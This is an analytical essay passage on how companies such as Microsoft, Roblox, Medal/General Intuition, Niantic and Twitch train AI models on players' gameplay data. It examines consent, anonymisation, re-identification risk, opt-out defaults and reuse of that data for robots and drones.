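A data-sharing agreement with Ninja Theory governed how the researchers could use the recordings. Their institutional review board, a committee that examines research involving people, approved the use, and Microsoft Research says it also worked with Microsoft's compliance teams. To reduce the risk to players, the team removed personally identifiable information, specified in the paper as the Xbox user ID.

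The players whose recordings trained the model had only accepted a licence, but the 27 game developers interviewed for the same paper gave informed consent. The researchers thanked the developers with a £40 voucher or invitations to two technical talks.

The licence was arguably enough. Players of an online game know that a server has to track what they do, and studios have ordinary reasons to keep match records, such as investigating cheating. The licence covered the recording, the researchers removed the account IDs, and it is hard to name anyone the project has harmed. The players also supplied only part of what Muse learned, since Ninja Theory's staff created the characters, maps and rules that appear in every frame.

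But accepting a licence to play a game is not informed consent to AI training. For consent to be informed, people need to understand the specific use and be able to refuse it without losing something unrelated. These players could not refuse and keep the game. They also could not have foreseen Muse, because by Microsoft Research's account the idea of training a transformer on the recordings came in December 2022, after the release of ChatGPT and two months after the recording ended. (Microsoft's data summary dates the first training to 12 January 2022, which fits that account only if the day and month are reversed.) The team had previously used the game for experiments on human-like navigation.

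A player would also find it hard to withdraw. Removing the user IDs protected players' privacy, but it left the researchers with no simple way to find one person's recordings and delete them on request.

When Microsoft announced Muse, many game developers worried about their jobs. Totilo (2025) reported in *Microsoft’s divisive new gaming AI uses years of players’ gameplay data* having seen no one discuss whose data the model had learned from.

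Clearer wording in the licence would help only those who read it. Hitmarker's *Sega's new Sonic "Chaos Hunt" ARG seemingly contains hidden terms* reports on an online promotional game whose players had to tick a box agreeing to terms that let Sega share their behavioural patterns with unnamed AI companies for training. The terms drew criticism when players discovered this permission. Children are even less able to judge such terms, which matters for Roblox's world model.

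A studio would treat players much more fairly if it asked about AI training separately and let them play whatever they answered. This would produce a smaller dataset, but the *Quake II* model suggests that a studio may not need hundreds of thousands of recordings from the public. Twenty people could record a week of play (168 hours) in a little over eight hours each, and the studio could explain the project to them and pay them. *Quake II* is older and probably easier to model, so this approach might not work as well for a team game with many characters.

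### Whether actions without names are anonymous

Kanervisto and colleagues describe the recordings as anonymised, but a player could still be identified without an account ID. If a player streamed one of the recorded matches under their own name, the video would show the same characters in the same places at the same moments as the recording. Anyone with access to both could match them without analysing the player's style.

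The researchers did not publish the full dataset because, they say, an impact assessment raised several concerns about sharing data from a game that is still on sale and whose active players may appear in the data. They do not list the concerns, and some may be commercial, but the mention of active players suggests that removing the IDs did not resolve the privacy concerns. In its data summary, Microsoft responds to a question about whether it used personal data for training by stating only that it follows all relevant laws.

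People can also be recognisable from their decisions. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed this with chess players on the website Lichess, using a method originally designed to recognise speakers by voice. They trained a similarity model, like those for headset movements, on 63.7 million games by 16,181 people. The model averages the embeddings of a player's games into one embedding for that player.

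The researchers tried to identify an unknown player by comparing 100 of the player's games with 100 other games from each candidate and choosing the closest match. In most tests they ignored everything before move 15, because many players memorise their openings.

| Candidates | Moves used | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| 400 Lichess players | From move 15 | 95% |
| 2,844 Lichess players | From move 15 | 86% |
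| 2,844 Lichess players | Whole game | 98% |
| 41,184 Lichess players | From move 15 | 54% |
| 2,157 high-ranked players | From move 15 | 31% |

Among 2,844 people, a random guess would be right about 0.04 per cent of the time. The model did just as well on players it had never trained on. It performed reasonably with as few as ten games for each candidate, and improved little beyond about 50. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that someone could use the method to link a player's accounts, including one used to try out new ideas in secret. Changing openings offers some protection. When the researchers divided one person's games as White into those that began with the king's pawn and those that began with the queen's pawn, the two sets looked, on average, as different as games by two different people.

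The chess study shows that choices alone can identify a person among thousands. This probably applies to *Bleeding Edge* too, and its recordings also capture the exact timing of every button press. But the chess study's accuracy figures do not carry over, because its model had 100 games known to come from one person. Without user IDs, the *Bleeding Edge* data is a large collection of separate recordings averaging about seven minutes. To identify a player, someone would first need named recordings of that player from elsewhere. Players can also switch characters, which may disguise them much as a new opening does in chess.

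Outsiders would struggle even to start identifying players, because Microsoft has published only 1,024 ten-second recordings. Ninja Theory collected the original recordings and could look up a player directly if it kept them with their user IDs.

The chess study is weaker evidence about Muse itself, because the researchers trained the chess model specifically to tell people apart. Muse learned from everyone's play pooled together, with no label for who was playing, and it has no way to output a player's name. Its internal representations might still reflect individual styles, but Kanervisto and colleagues did not test for this.

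### What the model may have memorised

A trained model can sometimes reproduce parts of the recordings it learned from, even if nobody gains access to the recordings themselves. Much of what Muse has memorised is harmless, such as the shape of a staircase in Skygarden. It would be more worrying if Muse, given one second of a player's match, reproduced what that player did over the next minute instead of generating typical play.

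Models are more likely to memorise what they see repeatedly, and the published settings allow a rough estimate of how often Muse saw each recording. The researchers trained on 80 per cent of the matches. At 1.4 billion frames and 556 tokens per frame, that is about 620 billion tokens. The largest model processed 200,000 batches of 2.5 million tokens, or 500 billion in all, so it saw each frame

500 ÷ 620 = 0.8 times

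on average. The 894-million-parameter model, which trained on much less data, saw each frame about five times.

The largest model is therefore unlikely to have memorised many whole matches, but this is only an estimate, and Kanervisto and colleagues report no test of it. They could run one, because they kept 10 per cent of the matches out of training. They could give Muse the first second of matches from both sets, then check whether it continued the training matches more accurately.

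The likely harm is small. Muse trained on no text or audio, so it cannot repeat a private message or a player's voice, and if it reproduced a few seconds of fighting, the footage would not include the player's name. A model that memorised someone's headset movements could expose much more.

### Copying a particular player

Muse imitates players as a group. One second of play is probably too little for it to pick up one person's habits and keep to them through a match, and the diversity test compared its actions only with those of all players combined.

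To imitate a particular player, someone would have to train a model on recordings known to be that player's. Researchers have done this in chess, with engines that predict one person's moves. According to McIlroy-Young and colleagues, such engines need thousands of a player's games to outperform a general model, far more than the 100 games used to identify someone. The people most exposed to imitation are therefore those who play a great deal in public, such as professionals and streamers.

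Removing names from Muse's dataset does not protect players whose games are public from being imitated, because an imitator can collect those games separately. The imitator might even start from Muse's published weights to copy a *Bleeding Edge* player.

Some players would welcome an AI copy of their playing style. It could show them their weaknesses or stand in for an absent teammate. But a rival could also practise against it before a tournament, and a studio could charge people to play against a champion's copy without paying the champion. Anonymity would not solve the problem, because everyone would already know whose style it was. Players would need a say in whether they could be copied, and perhaps a share of the money.

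## Roblox and training on a young player base's activity

Roblox has far more recorded play to learn from than Microsoft had for Muse, and most of the users whose ages it has checked are under 18. In early February 2026 the company showed a world model that generates playable video from a text prompt or an image. GamesRadar's *Roblox brags about its experimental AI tech* (2026) quotes the company's announcement on X, which described a research model running internally at 16 frames a second and 832 by 480 pixels. Stealthy Gaming reports that the training data included Roblox's 3D avatar and world interaction data. David Baszucki, Roblox's founder and chief executive, described the training data as "internal Roblox data, as well as open source video data".

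The internal data is valuable because the model, like Muse, must be trained on records of what players did. Ordinary video rarely comes with such records, but Roblox runs the games and its servers already track the avatars in them. The phrase "avatar and world interaction data" is vague. It could mean the paths avatars take, the objects they use, or much more, and it leaves unclear whose play Roblox used.

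### How much play, and whose

The fullest description of the data is in Roblox's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, published the same week. Roblox told investors that it had "unique data to train these models", including 12 billion hours of human interaction a month. It listed a 3D record of all avatar movement, facial expressions, billions of chat messages a day, and tens of millions of daily voice users. Users spent 35 billion hours on Roblox that quarter, or 11.7 billion a month, so the figure covers nearly all play. At 12 billion hours a month, Roblox users generate about 61,000 hours of play, the amount Muse was trained on, every 13 seconds.

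Roblox (2026) gave other figures on its earnings call on 5 February. Baszucki spoke of 13 billion hours, which had already appeared in Roblox's *Q3 2025 Shareholder Letter*, and of capturing about 30,000 years of interaction a day, which is only about 8 billion hours a month. Analysts on the call were asking whether other companies' AI could damage Roblox's business, which gave Baszucki a reason to stress how much data the company had. The figures are best read as a sales pitch about the data available, and they do not show how much of it went into any model.

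Baszucki also said that Roblox was using the 13 billion hours to train non-player characters (NPCs), the computer-controlled figures in a game. In an earlier interview with the investment firm a16z, he had suggested using five billion hours of "human opted-in data" on how people speak, move and go places together to build a better simulation of a human. It is unclear what users had opted in to. In a later quotation collected in swift.vc's *AI Index / Roblox Corporation*, Baszucki lists NPC behaviour among four types of model that Roblox is building itself. An NPC model depends more directly on players than a world model, which can learn a lot from scenery, because a convincing character has to be based on how people behave.

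Roblox has since changed direction on world models. It plans to combine its game engine with a video model in a system called Roblox Reality, and expected an early version in late 2026 or early 2027. The engine would keep track of the rules, the players and the position of each car, while the video model would add details such as water running down a windscreen. In June, Roblox (2026) announced that it had acquired the team and technology of Morpheus AI, a world-model company, and described how this work would speed up the project. Roblox does not name the sources of the training data in either announcement. A model that only redraws a scene may need less information about players' choices than the February model did, but it still has to learn from scenes, some of which could come from recorded play.

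Many Roblox players are children. Roblox reported that, of the users who had completed an age check by the end of June 2026, 35 per cent were under 13, 38 per cent were 13 to 17, and 27 per cent were adults. *A massive AI experiment is playing out in video games* (Olson, 2026) puts the number of daily users at 138 million. If the checked users were typical, about 100 million of these would be under 18, including 48 million under 13. The real numbers could be quite different, because fewer than half of daily users had been checked by the end of January, and people who avoid the check may be older or younger than those who take it.

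### What Roblox tells players and creators

Roblox describes its use of data in its privacy policy, which applies to everyone, and on a help page for people who build games. The help page, *AI data sharing*, explains the settings that control whether creators' work can train generative AI. It also contains Roblox's disclosure under AB 2013, a California law on AI training data. The disclosure lists "user activity on our platform" among the data sources for Roblox's public generative AI systems. The other sources are creators' work, public repositories, data bought from other companies, material generated internally, and data from contractors.

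The table combines the privacy policy, the creator settings and the disclosure.

| Data | Stated use | Who can refuse, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Body movement from a VR headset | Running the experience; not stored | Players, by not using a headset |
| Game state | Detecting rule-breaking | No switch described |
| How someone handles their device | Security and safety | No switch described |
| Which games someone plays | Recommending similar games | No switch described |
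| Camera video used to animate a face | Processed on the device and not sent to Roblox | Players, by leaving the camera feature off |
| Voice | Voice chat, safety and, where the law allows, training and product improvement | Players, by leaving voice off; in the European Economic Area (EEA) and Brazil, training requires consent |
| Chat and other posts | Moderation, training filters, improving the service | No switch described |
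| "User activity" | Training public generative AI systems, with personal information filtered out | No switch described |
| Published games, avatar items and paid assets | Training generative AI | Creators, with a switch |
| Free assets in Roblox's Creator Store | Training generative AI | Creators, only by not offering the asset free |

The creator switch is fairly generous in some respects. A creator can set a general preference and override it for individual works. If a creator stops sharing a work, Roblox promises to remove it from the training data within 30 days and to update any models trained on it within 365. The second promise matters more because it covers models already trained on the work. But "update" is vague. It could mean retraining the model without the work or something less thorough, and the old model could stay in use for up to a year.

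The weakness is that sharing is on by default for games, avatar items and paid assets published on or after 10 July 2024, unless the creator changes it. Roblox did at least leave sharing off by default for earlier work.

Neither the privacy policy nor the help page describes an equivalent switch for players. Players can ask Roblox to delete their personal information, and parents of children under 13 can also ask it to stop collecting or using their child's information. Users in the EEA can object to some uses, but they must give reasons relating to their own situation, and Roblox can refuse if it shows compelling grounds to continue. Americans may have further rights depending on their state. Using any of these rights requires writing to the company, and none comes with the 30-day and 365-day deadlines that creators get.

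Roblox's policy is to delete or de-identify personal information it no longer needs. As with Muse, once the account IDs are gone, the company may also be unable to find a player's records to fulfil a deletion request.

### What an outsider cannot tell

Roblox tells headset users that it does not store their movements, but tells shareholders that it has a 3D record of all avatar movement. Both statements could be true. People on phones and computers move their avatars by tapping the screen or pressing keys, so Roblox could record those avatars without storing anyone's body movements. The facial expressions could also be animation values that the device calculates from the camera image, without the video leaving the device. These explanations are plausible, but nobody outside the company can check them.

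"User activity" is also ambiguous. It might mean full records of play, or only the requests people type into Roblox's AI tools and their ratings of the results. Elsewhere in the disclosure, Roblox describes the training data as text, audio, visual content, annotations, ratings and preferences, which fits the narrower meaning better. It gives the size of the training data as up to "over 3 million distinct assets", a measure that suits 3D models better than hours of play. The disclosure therefore does not establish that any public tool has learned from how people play.

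The disclosure may not cover the February world model, because Roblox was running it only internally. If it doesn't, the promise to filter out personal information may not apply to the model either. On the earnings call, Baszucki said that the company captures interaction data in a "privacy compliant way", but he did not describe the method.

A parent cannot tell whether Roblox trains generative models on play by children under 13. The company says it follows the US law on children's online privacy, and it limits how it uses these children's identifiers, such as IP addresses and device IDs. The permitted uses include running the service, security and personalisation, but not training generative AI. However, that limit might not cover a record of play without an identifier. Neither the policy nor the disclosure commits Roblox to leaving young children out of its training data, though the company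 may well do so.

A creator's opt-out covers the game itself, including its scripts, but Roblox does not explain whether it also covers what visitors do inside the game. A creator who shares a game with Roblox has not asked the visitors whether they want to share anything.

### The case for Roblox's approach

Roblox argues that the people who supply the data get better tools in return. In Sequoia Capital's *Roblox’s Stef Corazza*, Corazza, who worked on AI for creators at Roblox, describes an exchange in which the community shares data and the company uses it to build an AI assistant that creators can use for free. Corazza says that Roblox is not making money from the data, but this is true only in a narrow sense, since better tools lead to more games, which bring more spending.

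According to Olson, more than 500,000 users have tried Build, which lets people make a game by describing it in ordinary language, and they have published over 70,000 games. Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*, reports that in October, developers had used AI to speed up the creation of more than 80 of the 100 games with the most hours played. Vlad Loktev, Roblox's chief creator officer, expects millions of people who could not make games before to start making them. Many of these new creators will presumably be children, who also play other people's games.

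These figures are good evidence that AI tools are popular, but only weak evidence that Roblox needs records of play to make them. An assistant that writes scripts can learn mostly from other scripts, and a tool that generates cars can learn from 3D models. The case for using records of play is stronger for NPCs and world models, which have to learn how people act and how a world responds to them.

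The case for training on players' activity is even stronger when the purpose is safety. Roblox has trained models to detect abuse in voice chat and attempts to endanger children. A model that protects children needs to recognise how adults approach them and how children reply, and it would work badly if everyone could withdraw their messages from training. A platform could reasonably give players less choice over whether their data trains safety models than over whether it trains models that generate entertainment.

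Roblox also says that it filters out personal information and splits creators' data into tokens, or small snippets, to make it more anonymous. It says it keeps the data only as long as the data helps improve the models, and does not give third parties the data that creators share.

Filtering helps because it can remove a child's name or address from a chat message before training. Splitting the data into tokens is much less reassuring. Muse's training data also consisted entirely of tokens, and tokens normally stay in order so that the model can learn what follows what. A name split into two tokens is still a name if they stay next to each other. Splitting would protect people only if Roblox also separated or shuffled the tokens, which it does not claim to do.

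Filtering also has limits, because a player's style can be recognisable without a name, as it was for the Lichess chess players. But to identify someone this way, an outsider would need the training data or a model that had memorised parts of it. The chance that a world model exposes a particular child is probably small, at least while Roblox doesn't share the data. For most players, the more serious complaint is that nobody asked their permission to train on their activity.

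### The case against it

GamesRadar and the social media posts it quotes mostly mocked how the February demonstration looked. In it, a short prompt about a woman in a glowing cave produced a figure that closely resembled a character from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, another company's game. The likeness may have come from video in the training data or from an image Roblox used as a prompt. The players' data deserves at least as much attention.

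Children are poorly placed to agree to this use of their play. A nine-year-old can understand that a game needs to know where the avatar is, but would find it much harder to understand that a company might use the same record to build artificial players, and to decide whether that is a fair exchange. Roblox's privacy policy includes the broad purpose "to research relevant technologies". An adult who read that phrase before February 2026 would have had little reason to think of a world model. Asking parents would help with the youngest players, but parents would need the same missing facts to make a sensible decision.

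Defaults matter because most people leave settings as they are. A creator who has never opened the data-sharing settings still shares every new game, and some creators are children too. Creators see the choice each time they publish, which is an advantage over a licence agreement, but someone eager to publish their first game may not stop to think about it. Players don't get this choice because the company has made it for them.

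Broad categories also make it hard to catch mistakes. In October 2026, Open3DLab, a site for sharing 3D models, said that a crawler linked to Roblox had copied 1,027 files, which the site believed were for AI training (Tom's Hardware, *Open3DLab accuses Roblox of downloading 145GB of 3D assets for AI training*). Roblox denies training AI on them, according to Qué!'s *Roblox habría descargado 145 GB de modelos 3D* (2026). Roblox's disclosure lists public repositories with permissive licences as a source but doesn't name any, so the site cannot use it to find out whether its files were included. Although the dispute does not involve players' data, a player who wants to know whether a particular kind of play data was included has the same difficulty.

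### What the disclosure law achieved

In its Californian disclosure, Roblox stated that it trains public AI systems on some form of user activity, and that it began compiling datasets for generative AI in 2023 and still does so. It also publicly committed to filtering personal information. If a former employee or a leaked dataset showed that it had not done this, regulators and users could cite this commitment against the company.

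Roblox's page explaining AI training does not give a player or parent enough information to make a decision. It lists the sources for all the company's public systems together and notes that they vary by system, so a reader cannot match any source to any tool. It gives no separate figure for user activity and no breakdown by age. Shareholders learned considerably more about the data from the February letter than players could from this page. Roblox had a commercial reason to be specific with investors, and the law evidently did not lead it to be as specific with everyone else.

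A more useful disclosure would cover each model separately, including research models trained on users' data. It would state whether each model learned from movement, chat, voice or records of play, and whether any of that data came from children under 13. Roblox could publish this without revealing how its models work.

Roblox could also give players a switch like the one creators have, with the same deadlines, and leave it off for children. It would have to apply the choice before removing account IDs. Volunteers might play differently from everyone else, which could make the models less representative, but Roblox would still have plenty of data. If players responsible for 1 per cent of its hours agreed, it would have 120 million hours a month, nearly 2,000 times as much play as Microsoft used for Muse.

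## Medal and Pokémon Go, play data reused for robots and agents

Microsoft and Roblox have used recorded play mostly to build models for games. General Intuition and Niantic Spatial use it to build models for machines in the physical world. General Intuition trains its models on clips that people save with Medal, a program for sharing moments from games. Niantic Spatial trained its models partly on *Pokémon Go* players' videos of landmarks.

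### From a saved clip to a robot

Medal runs in the background while someone plays a video game. When the player presses a button, Medal saves the last 15, 30 or 60 seconds as a clip to share with friends. More than 17 million people use it each month, and they are on course to upload three billion clips a year, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026). Medal and General Intuition have the same parent company, and Pim de Witte founded both.

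In an interview with the games podcast Naavik (2025), de Witte said these clips suit training better than YouTube videos because Medal records what the player did at each moment and can label the clip with those actions. The view also turns with the player's mouse, which shows roughly what the player was looking at. In ordinary video, people often react to things outside the frame, so a model may learn to treat their decisions as having no cause.

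General Intuition trains its model to predict hidden actions in a sequence from the video frames. This is imitation learning, as with Microsoft's Muse, but Medal's clips come from tens of thousands of games, according to Sources' *A new bet on what comes after LLMs*. A customer sends the finished model a stream of images and gets back the action a player would probably take. The first customers were game studios that wanted bots with human limitations that use only what a player could see. The company also trains on data about players' skill so that studios can choose how good their bots are.

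In GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, published in June 2026, De Witte said that the company's models had transferred to real robots much faster than it expected, though he gave no figures for how well the robots work. The company is also aiming at self-driving cars. De Witte says that players of driving simulators have more accidents on any given day than everyone in the United States, which gives a model many examples of events that real cars seldom meet. That is a sensible reason to want the data, but players lose nothing by crashing in a game, so they probably drive less carefully than they would on a real road.

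### How a key press becomes "jump"

A record of every key a player presses would include passwords and private messages, so Medal tries to avoid making one. Medal describes its method in a technical post about overlays, which display a player's inputs on top of the video. The app checks on the player's computer whether each input is a known action in that game. If it is, the app translates it into a simple label such as "jump" or "rudder-left" and discards the original. People had to create the labels for each game, which de Witte says took a long time.

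Translating key presses into game actions would not by itself hide typing. Many games use the W, A, S and D keys to move forward, left, back and right. Someone who typed "sad" into the chat could produce the labels "back, left, right", and anyone who knew the controls could turn them back into letters. So Medal also tries to detect typing. When the pattern of key presses looks like text, the app stops capturing input until the key presses stop. It also ignores sequences of numbers, and stops recording altogether when the player switches to another window. In Medal's example, a 15-second clip of a login screen, the app ignores the six seconds when the player enters a username and password.

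Before a clip leaves the computer, the app scans it and warns the player if it seems to contain sensitive information. AI models in Medal's cloud then check it again, and staff review anything the checks flag. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes Medal's employees more likely to see sensitive clips than ordinary ones.

Medal says nobody, including Medal itself, can work back from the labels to what somebody typed. This claim depends on the typing detector, and the post does not report how often it fails. Players with unusual controls can also choose to let the app track the whole keyboard. If a clip includes an overlay, anyone who watches it can see the player's inputs.

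The design protects a player's secrets, but its labels still capture the player's skill because they record what the player did and when. De Witte told Naavik that raw key presses are "complete noise" in training, because the model should learn to move forward rather than to press W. If so, the company loses very little by discarding them. It is also unclear from the post whether precisely timed labels could make a player recognisable, as choices of moves can in chess.

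### The default and the way out

Medal's *Opt-Out of AI Training*, a help page last changed in October 2026, says that Medal may use uploaded clips and associated metadata while a setting called "AI Research and Development" is on, and explains how to turn it off. This implies that the setting is on by default, although the page does not state it outright. Medal is similarly indirect in a longer post about General Intuition, which says that its own staff happily leave these features on and that anyone can turn them off "with no downsides". In offering this choice, Medal treats players better than Ninja Theory did, since *Bleeding Edge* players could refuse recording only by giving up the game.

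Medal's posts do not give the date it started training on clips or mention a message to every user, but they do show how its explanation changed. The technical post about overlays places the opt-out in a menu that Medal has since stopped using for it, so it is the older of the two. In that post, Medal told users that the new features could support research "to improve gaming", such as checking speedruns, catching cheats and reducing lag, but did not mention robots or cars.

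The longer post does mention driving. It links to the Naavik interview from the end of 2025, so Medal must have published or updated the post after that interview. By then General Intuition had already built its first models and had announced itself publicly in October 2025.

Players could hardly have foreseen this use before the company did. De Witte traces the idea to mid-2024, when Medal was already several years old, and calls it an "accidental find". While working for Doctors Without Borders, he had lunch with Google DeepMind employees who thought video games were a path to artificial general intelligence. He thought this was silly at the time and did not connect it with Medal until much later.

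Many of the clips have sentimental value. De Witte says that games were the only way for many teenagers to make memories with friends during the pandemic, and that Medal now holds most of those memories. Clips from that period lack the newer action labels, but the setting covers uploaded clips in general. Medal's posts do not exclude clips that children or teenagers recorded.

Medal promises that opting out "will remove all of your past data". This presumably means the data set aside for training, since people who opt out can keep using Medal. Medal gives no deadline and does not explain what happens to models already trained on the clips. Fortune (2023) describes how UK Biobank, a large health database, asked the Stanford scientist James Zou to stop using some participants' data after he had trained a model on it. Removing one person's data from a trained model was nearly impossible without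 retraining it from scratch. Roblox, unlike Medal, tells creators that it will update its models within 365 days.

A user can also formally ask Medal to delete personal data. According to its *Privacy Requests (DSAR)* page, Medal aims to reply within 30 days, or 60 for complex requests, and deletion may require closing the account.

### What the clips are worth

On 29 September 2026, General Intuition announced that it had raised another $220 million at a $6.2 billion valuation, nearly triple that of January. *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* (Takahashi, 2026) puts the company's total funding at more than $650 million. De Witte told investors and recruits that leading robotics and world models train on less than 1 per cent of the action data available to his company.

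Spread over Medal's monthly users, the valuation comes to

$6.2 billion ÷ 17 million = about $365 each.

This overstates what the clips are worth, because investors are also paying for the researchers, the models and the business's prospects. An earlier offer for the data alone is a more direct measure. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company turned down a $500 million bid from OpenAI for its gaming video data. That would be about $29 for each of today's users. De Witte declined to discuss OpenAI with Naavik.

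No single player could charge either amount, because removing one person's clips would hardly change the model. Players would have bargaining power only if many of them acted together. Sacra's *Consent Shifts Threaten Data Moat*, written for investors, treats this as a serious risk to General Intuition. It argues that the company's advantage depends partly on permission, so the usable data could shrink if people became less comfortable with training, even if the models stayed just as good.

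Medal's users get a free service in return, and Medal says the models will power new features such as better captions and automatic highlight reels. General Intuition has also started paying some people directly, through a separate platform called Nerve. General Intuition's *Nerve Privacy Policy* (2026), a draft from before the public launch, says that Nerve pays adults to play particular games so that it can train AI models on the recordings. The purpose should therefore be clear to anyone who signs up.

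But Nerve collects far more than Medal does. It records which keys people press, when, and for how long, as well as voice and text chat where its recorder picks them up. Players must also supply identity documents and tax details to withdraw their earnings. The policy lists the raw inputs among the data used for training, which seems to contradict de Witte's remark that they are noise.

Nerve owns the recordings and keeps them indefinitely, even if the player closes the account. A player can ask Nerve to separate the recordings from identifying information, but only where this is technically feasible and does not reduce their value for training. So players are paid for giving up privacy and the chance to change their minds, as well as for their time. The policy is better on disputes over pay, because a player can ask for an explanation and a human review if an automated check decides that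 a session does not count.

### Pokémon Go's landmark scans

*Pokémon Go* is a 2016 phone game that draws creatures over the camera's view of the street. In 2020 it began offering in-game rewards to players who scanned statues and other landmarks with their cameras, according to Popular Science's *‘Pokémon Go’ players unknowingly trained delivery robots with 30 billion images*. Players had to opt in to the feature and upload each recording. Because many people scanned the same places, the game's owner, Niantic, obtained views from different angles and heights and in different weather.

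404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World* reported Niantic's announcement, made while it still owned the game, that it was training a "Large Geospatial Model" on players' data. Niantic sold its games business in 2025 for $3.5 billion, and a spin-off called Niantic Spatial took on the mapping work. The resulting system compares a camera's image with stored images and models of the area to work out where the camera is, reportedly to within a few centimetres. This is useful among tall buildings, which interfere with GPS signals.

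In March 2026, Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Coco Robotics, which has about 1,000 delivery robots in cities including Los Angeles, Chicago and Helsinki. *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coco was deploying Niantic Spatial's system to guide them. Coco's chief executive told Gioino that the collaboration was at a very early stage and that the companies were still working out how to add the system to Coco's existing technology, so it is uncertain how much the robots relied on it at that point.

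Both articles say that players supplied 30 billion images. Niantic Spatial agrees that it built the first version of its positioning system from scans that users chose to take, but adds that "no single source defines the model" and that the model increasingly learns from business customers' data. Its statements about player data concern only these scans, which implies that ordinary play, such as walking around and catching Pokémon, did not train the model. *Did Pokémon GO Scans Help Build Drone Tech?*, from the player site Pokémon GO Hub, also distinguishes the scans from ordinary play.

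Some later reports misstated the figure of 30 billion images. *Pokémon Go Scans May Have Been Used to Train US Military Drones* (Midlane, 2026) refers to 30 billion scans, which would mean about 130 from each of the 230 million people who played each month at the game's peak. Gioino mentions hundreds of millions of scans. If there were 300 million, 30 billion images would be 100 per scan, which is plausible for a short video.

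Niantic Spatial's chief executive, John Hanke, has said that making Pikachu run around realistically and getting a robot safely through a city are "actually the same problem". The comparison is fair as engineering, since both the phone and the robot need to know exactly where they are. But purpose limitation concerns what people understood they were providing data for. Someone filming a statue could guess that Niantic would use the video to map the place, and perhaps to put a Pokémon on the statue, but had much less reason to expect that the video would help robots deliver pizza.

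### From scans to drones

In June 2026, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* linked the scans to possible military use, which is even further from their original purpose. Niantic Spatial had announced a partnership in December 2025 with Vantor, whose drone software customers include some militaries. The two companies want drones and people on the ground to be able to find their positions when GPS is unavailable or jammed. Taylor (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones* that Vantor's chief product officer had described the benefits in terms of "the modern battle space".

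Both companies told Taylor that Niantic Spatial had not given Vantor any scans from the game and that the partnership was still in its early stages. Niantic Spatial added that players had submitted scans voluntarily, under the terms at the time. Android Authority updated *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their targets?* (2026) after the company issued a statement. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* also reported the denial, but noted that the scans had helped build Niantic's AI models.

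The concern can be valid even if the denial is true, because Niantic Spatial can keep every recording to itself and still license a model trained on them. If that model helped a drone navigate, the players would have contributed even though Vantor never received a scan. The reports establish that this is possible, but not that it has happened. Still, a promise not to share data offers players little reassurance if it doesn't cover models trained on that data.

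Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, told Taylor that most people don't read long legal documents before playing a game, and called for rules based on whether a use of data is fair and reasonable. Some players would probably be glad to help an army navigate and others would be appalled, but neither group could express that view by opting in to a scanning feature years earlier.

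### What an opt-out shows about consent

Users of Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, have to opt out of AI training, whereas *Pokémon Go* players had to do something before Niantic received a scan. In August 2026 Twitch added a setting that reads "Allow your channel content to train generative AI content models at Amazon". According to 404 Media's *Twitch is Mining Peoples' Streams to Train Amazon's AI*, the setting was on for everyone and was at the bottom of the security settings page. TechRadar's *If it was opt in, nobody would opt in* reports that it covers live streams, their chat, saved videos and clips.

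Mike Minton, Twitch's chief product officer, explained on a livestream why the setting was on by default. "If it was opt in, nobody would opt in," he said, as quoted in HotHardware's *Twitch Sparks Backlash For Enrolling Streamers In Amazon AI Training*. His explanation undermines any claim that users who leave the setting on have agreed to it, because Twitch chose the default believing they would not agree if asked.

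Minton's remark doesn't prove that everyone objects, because people tend to stay with the default, as the law professor Woodrow Hartzog told WIRED. Suppose that only 5 per cent of users open the settings page. At most 5 per cent will take part if the setting is off by default, and at least 95 per cent will if it is on, even if users' opinions are the same in both cases.

A company could find out whether its users accept AI training on their data by asking a yes-or-no question with neither answer preselected. Medal could easily do this when a user next uploads a clip. It would almost certainly get less data, which is presumably why such questions are rare. PPC Land reports on a study which found that eight of ten popular social media platforms enrolled users in AI training by default.

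Using data by default is easier to defend when the new use is close to the original one. Someone who saves clips with Medal would probably expect it to study them to improve clip trimming, and might be annoyed if it kept asking for permission. Training robots is much further from the reason they saved the clips. Yet Medal describes both uses under a single research setting. Two settings, with the one for outside uses off by default, would follow the principle of purpose limitation much more closely.

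### Bystanders, payment and withdrawal

The table compares the three ways in which players supplied data for machines that work outside the game.

| | Medal | Nerve | *Pokémon Go* scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How players take part | Apparently by default | By signing up for paid tasks | By filming each scan |
| Could they foresee the use? | Not before about 2025 | Yes, at least in general terms | Mapping, but hardly drones |
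| What they receive | A free service and new features | Money | In-game rewards |
| What leaving does | Removes past data, with no promise about trained models | Stops new recording, but Nerve keeps the old | Stops new scans |

All of these arrangements collect data from some people without asking them. A clip from a team game shows what the other players did, and often their usernames. It may also include their voices, since Medal's plans for automatic captions depend on clips containing speech. A teammate who has never installed Medal has no setting to turn off, and one who has opted out can still appear in a friend's clip. The problem is worse on Nerve, because one player gets paid for a recording that may contain another player's conversation. According to General Intuition's draft policy, its contracts stop researchers and customers from re-identifying individual users, but this may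 not help someone whose friends know their voice.

Twitch's setting has a similar gap. The channel owner controls it, but it also covers the chat, so a viewer's messages could be used for training because the streamer never opened the settings page.

A video of a statue in a busy square can also record passers-by. But the finished model affects bystanders more, because it can recognise places. Popular Science points out that police might like a tool that works out where somebody took a photograph, though Niantic Spatial has not suggested that it plans to offer them one. Such a tool could locate people who have never played *Pokémon Go*.

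Payment makes an exchange more honest, but not necessarily fair. An in-game item may have been a reasonable reward for two minutes of filming, but it looks less generous now that companies pay to use the mapping system the scans helped build. However, the system's value came largely from years of engineering and from combining millions of people's scans, and Niantic could not have known in 2020 what the scans would be worth. A share of later income would handle this uncertainty better than a fixed payment, but the company would have to keep records of who contributed what, which would make the data less private.

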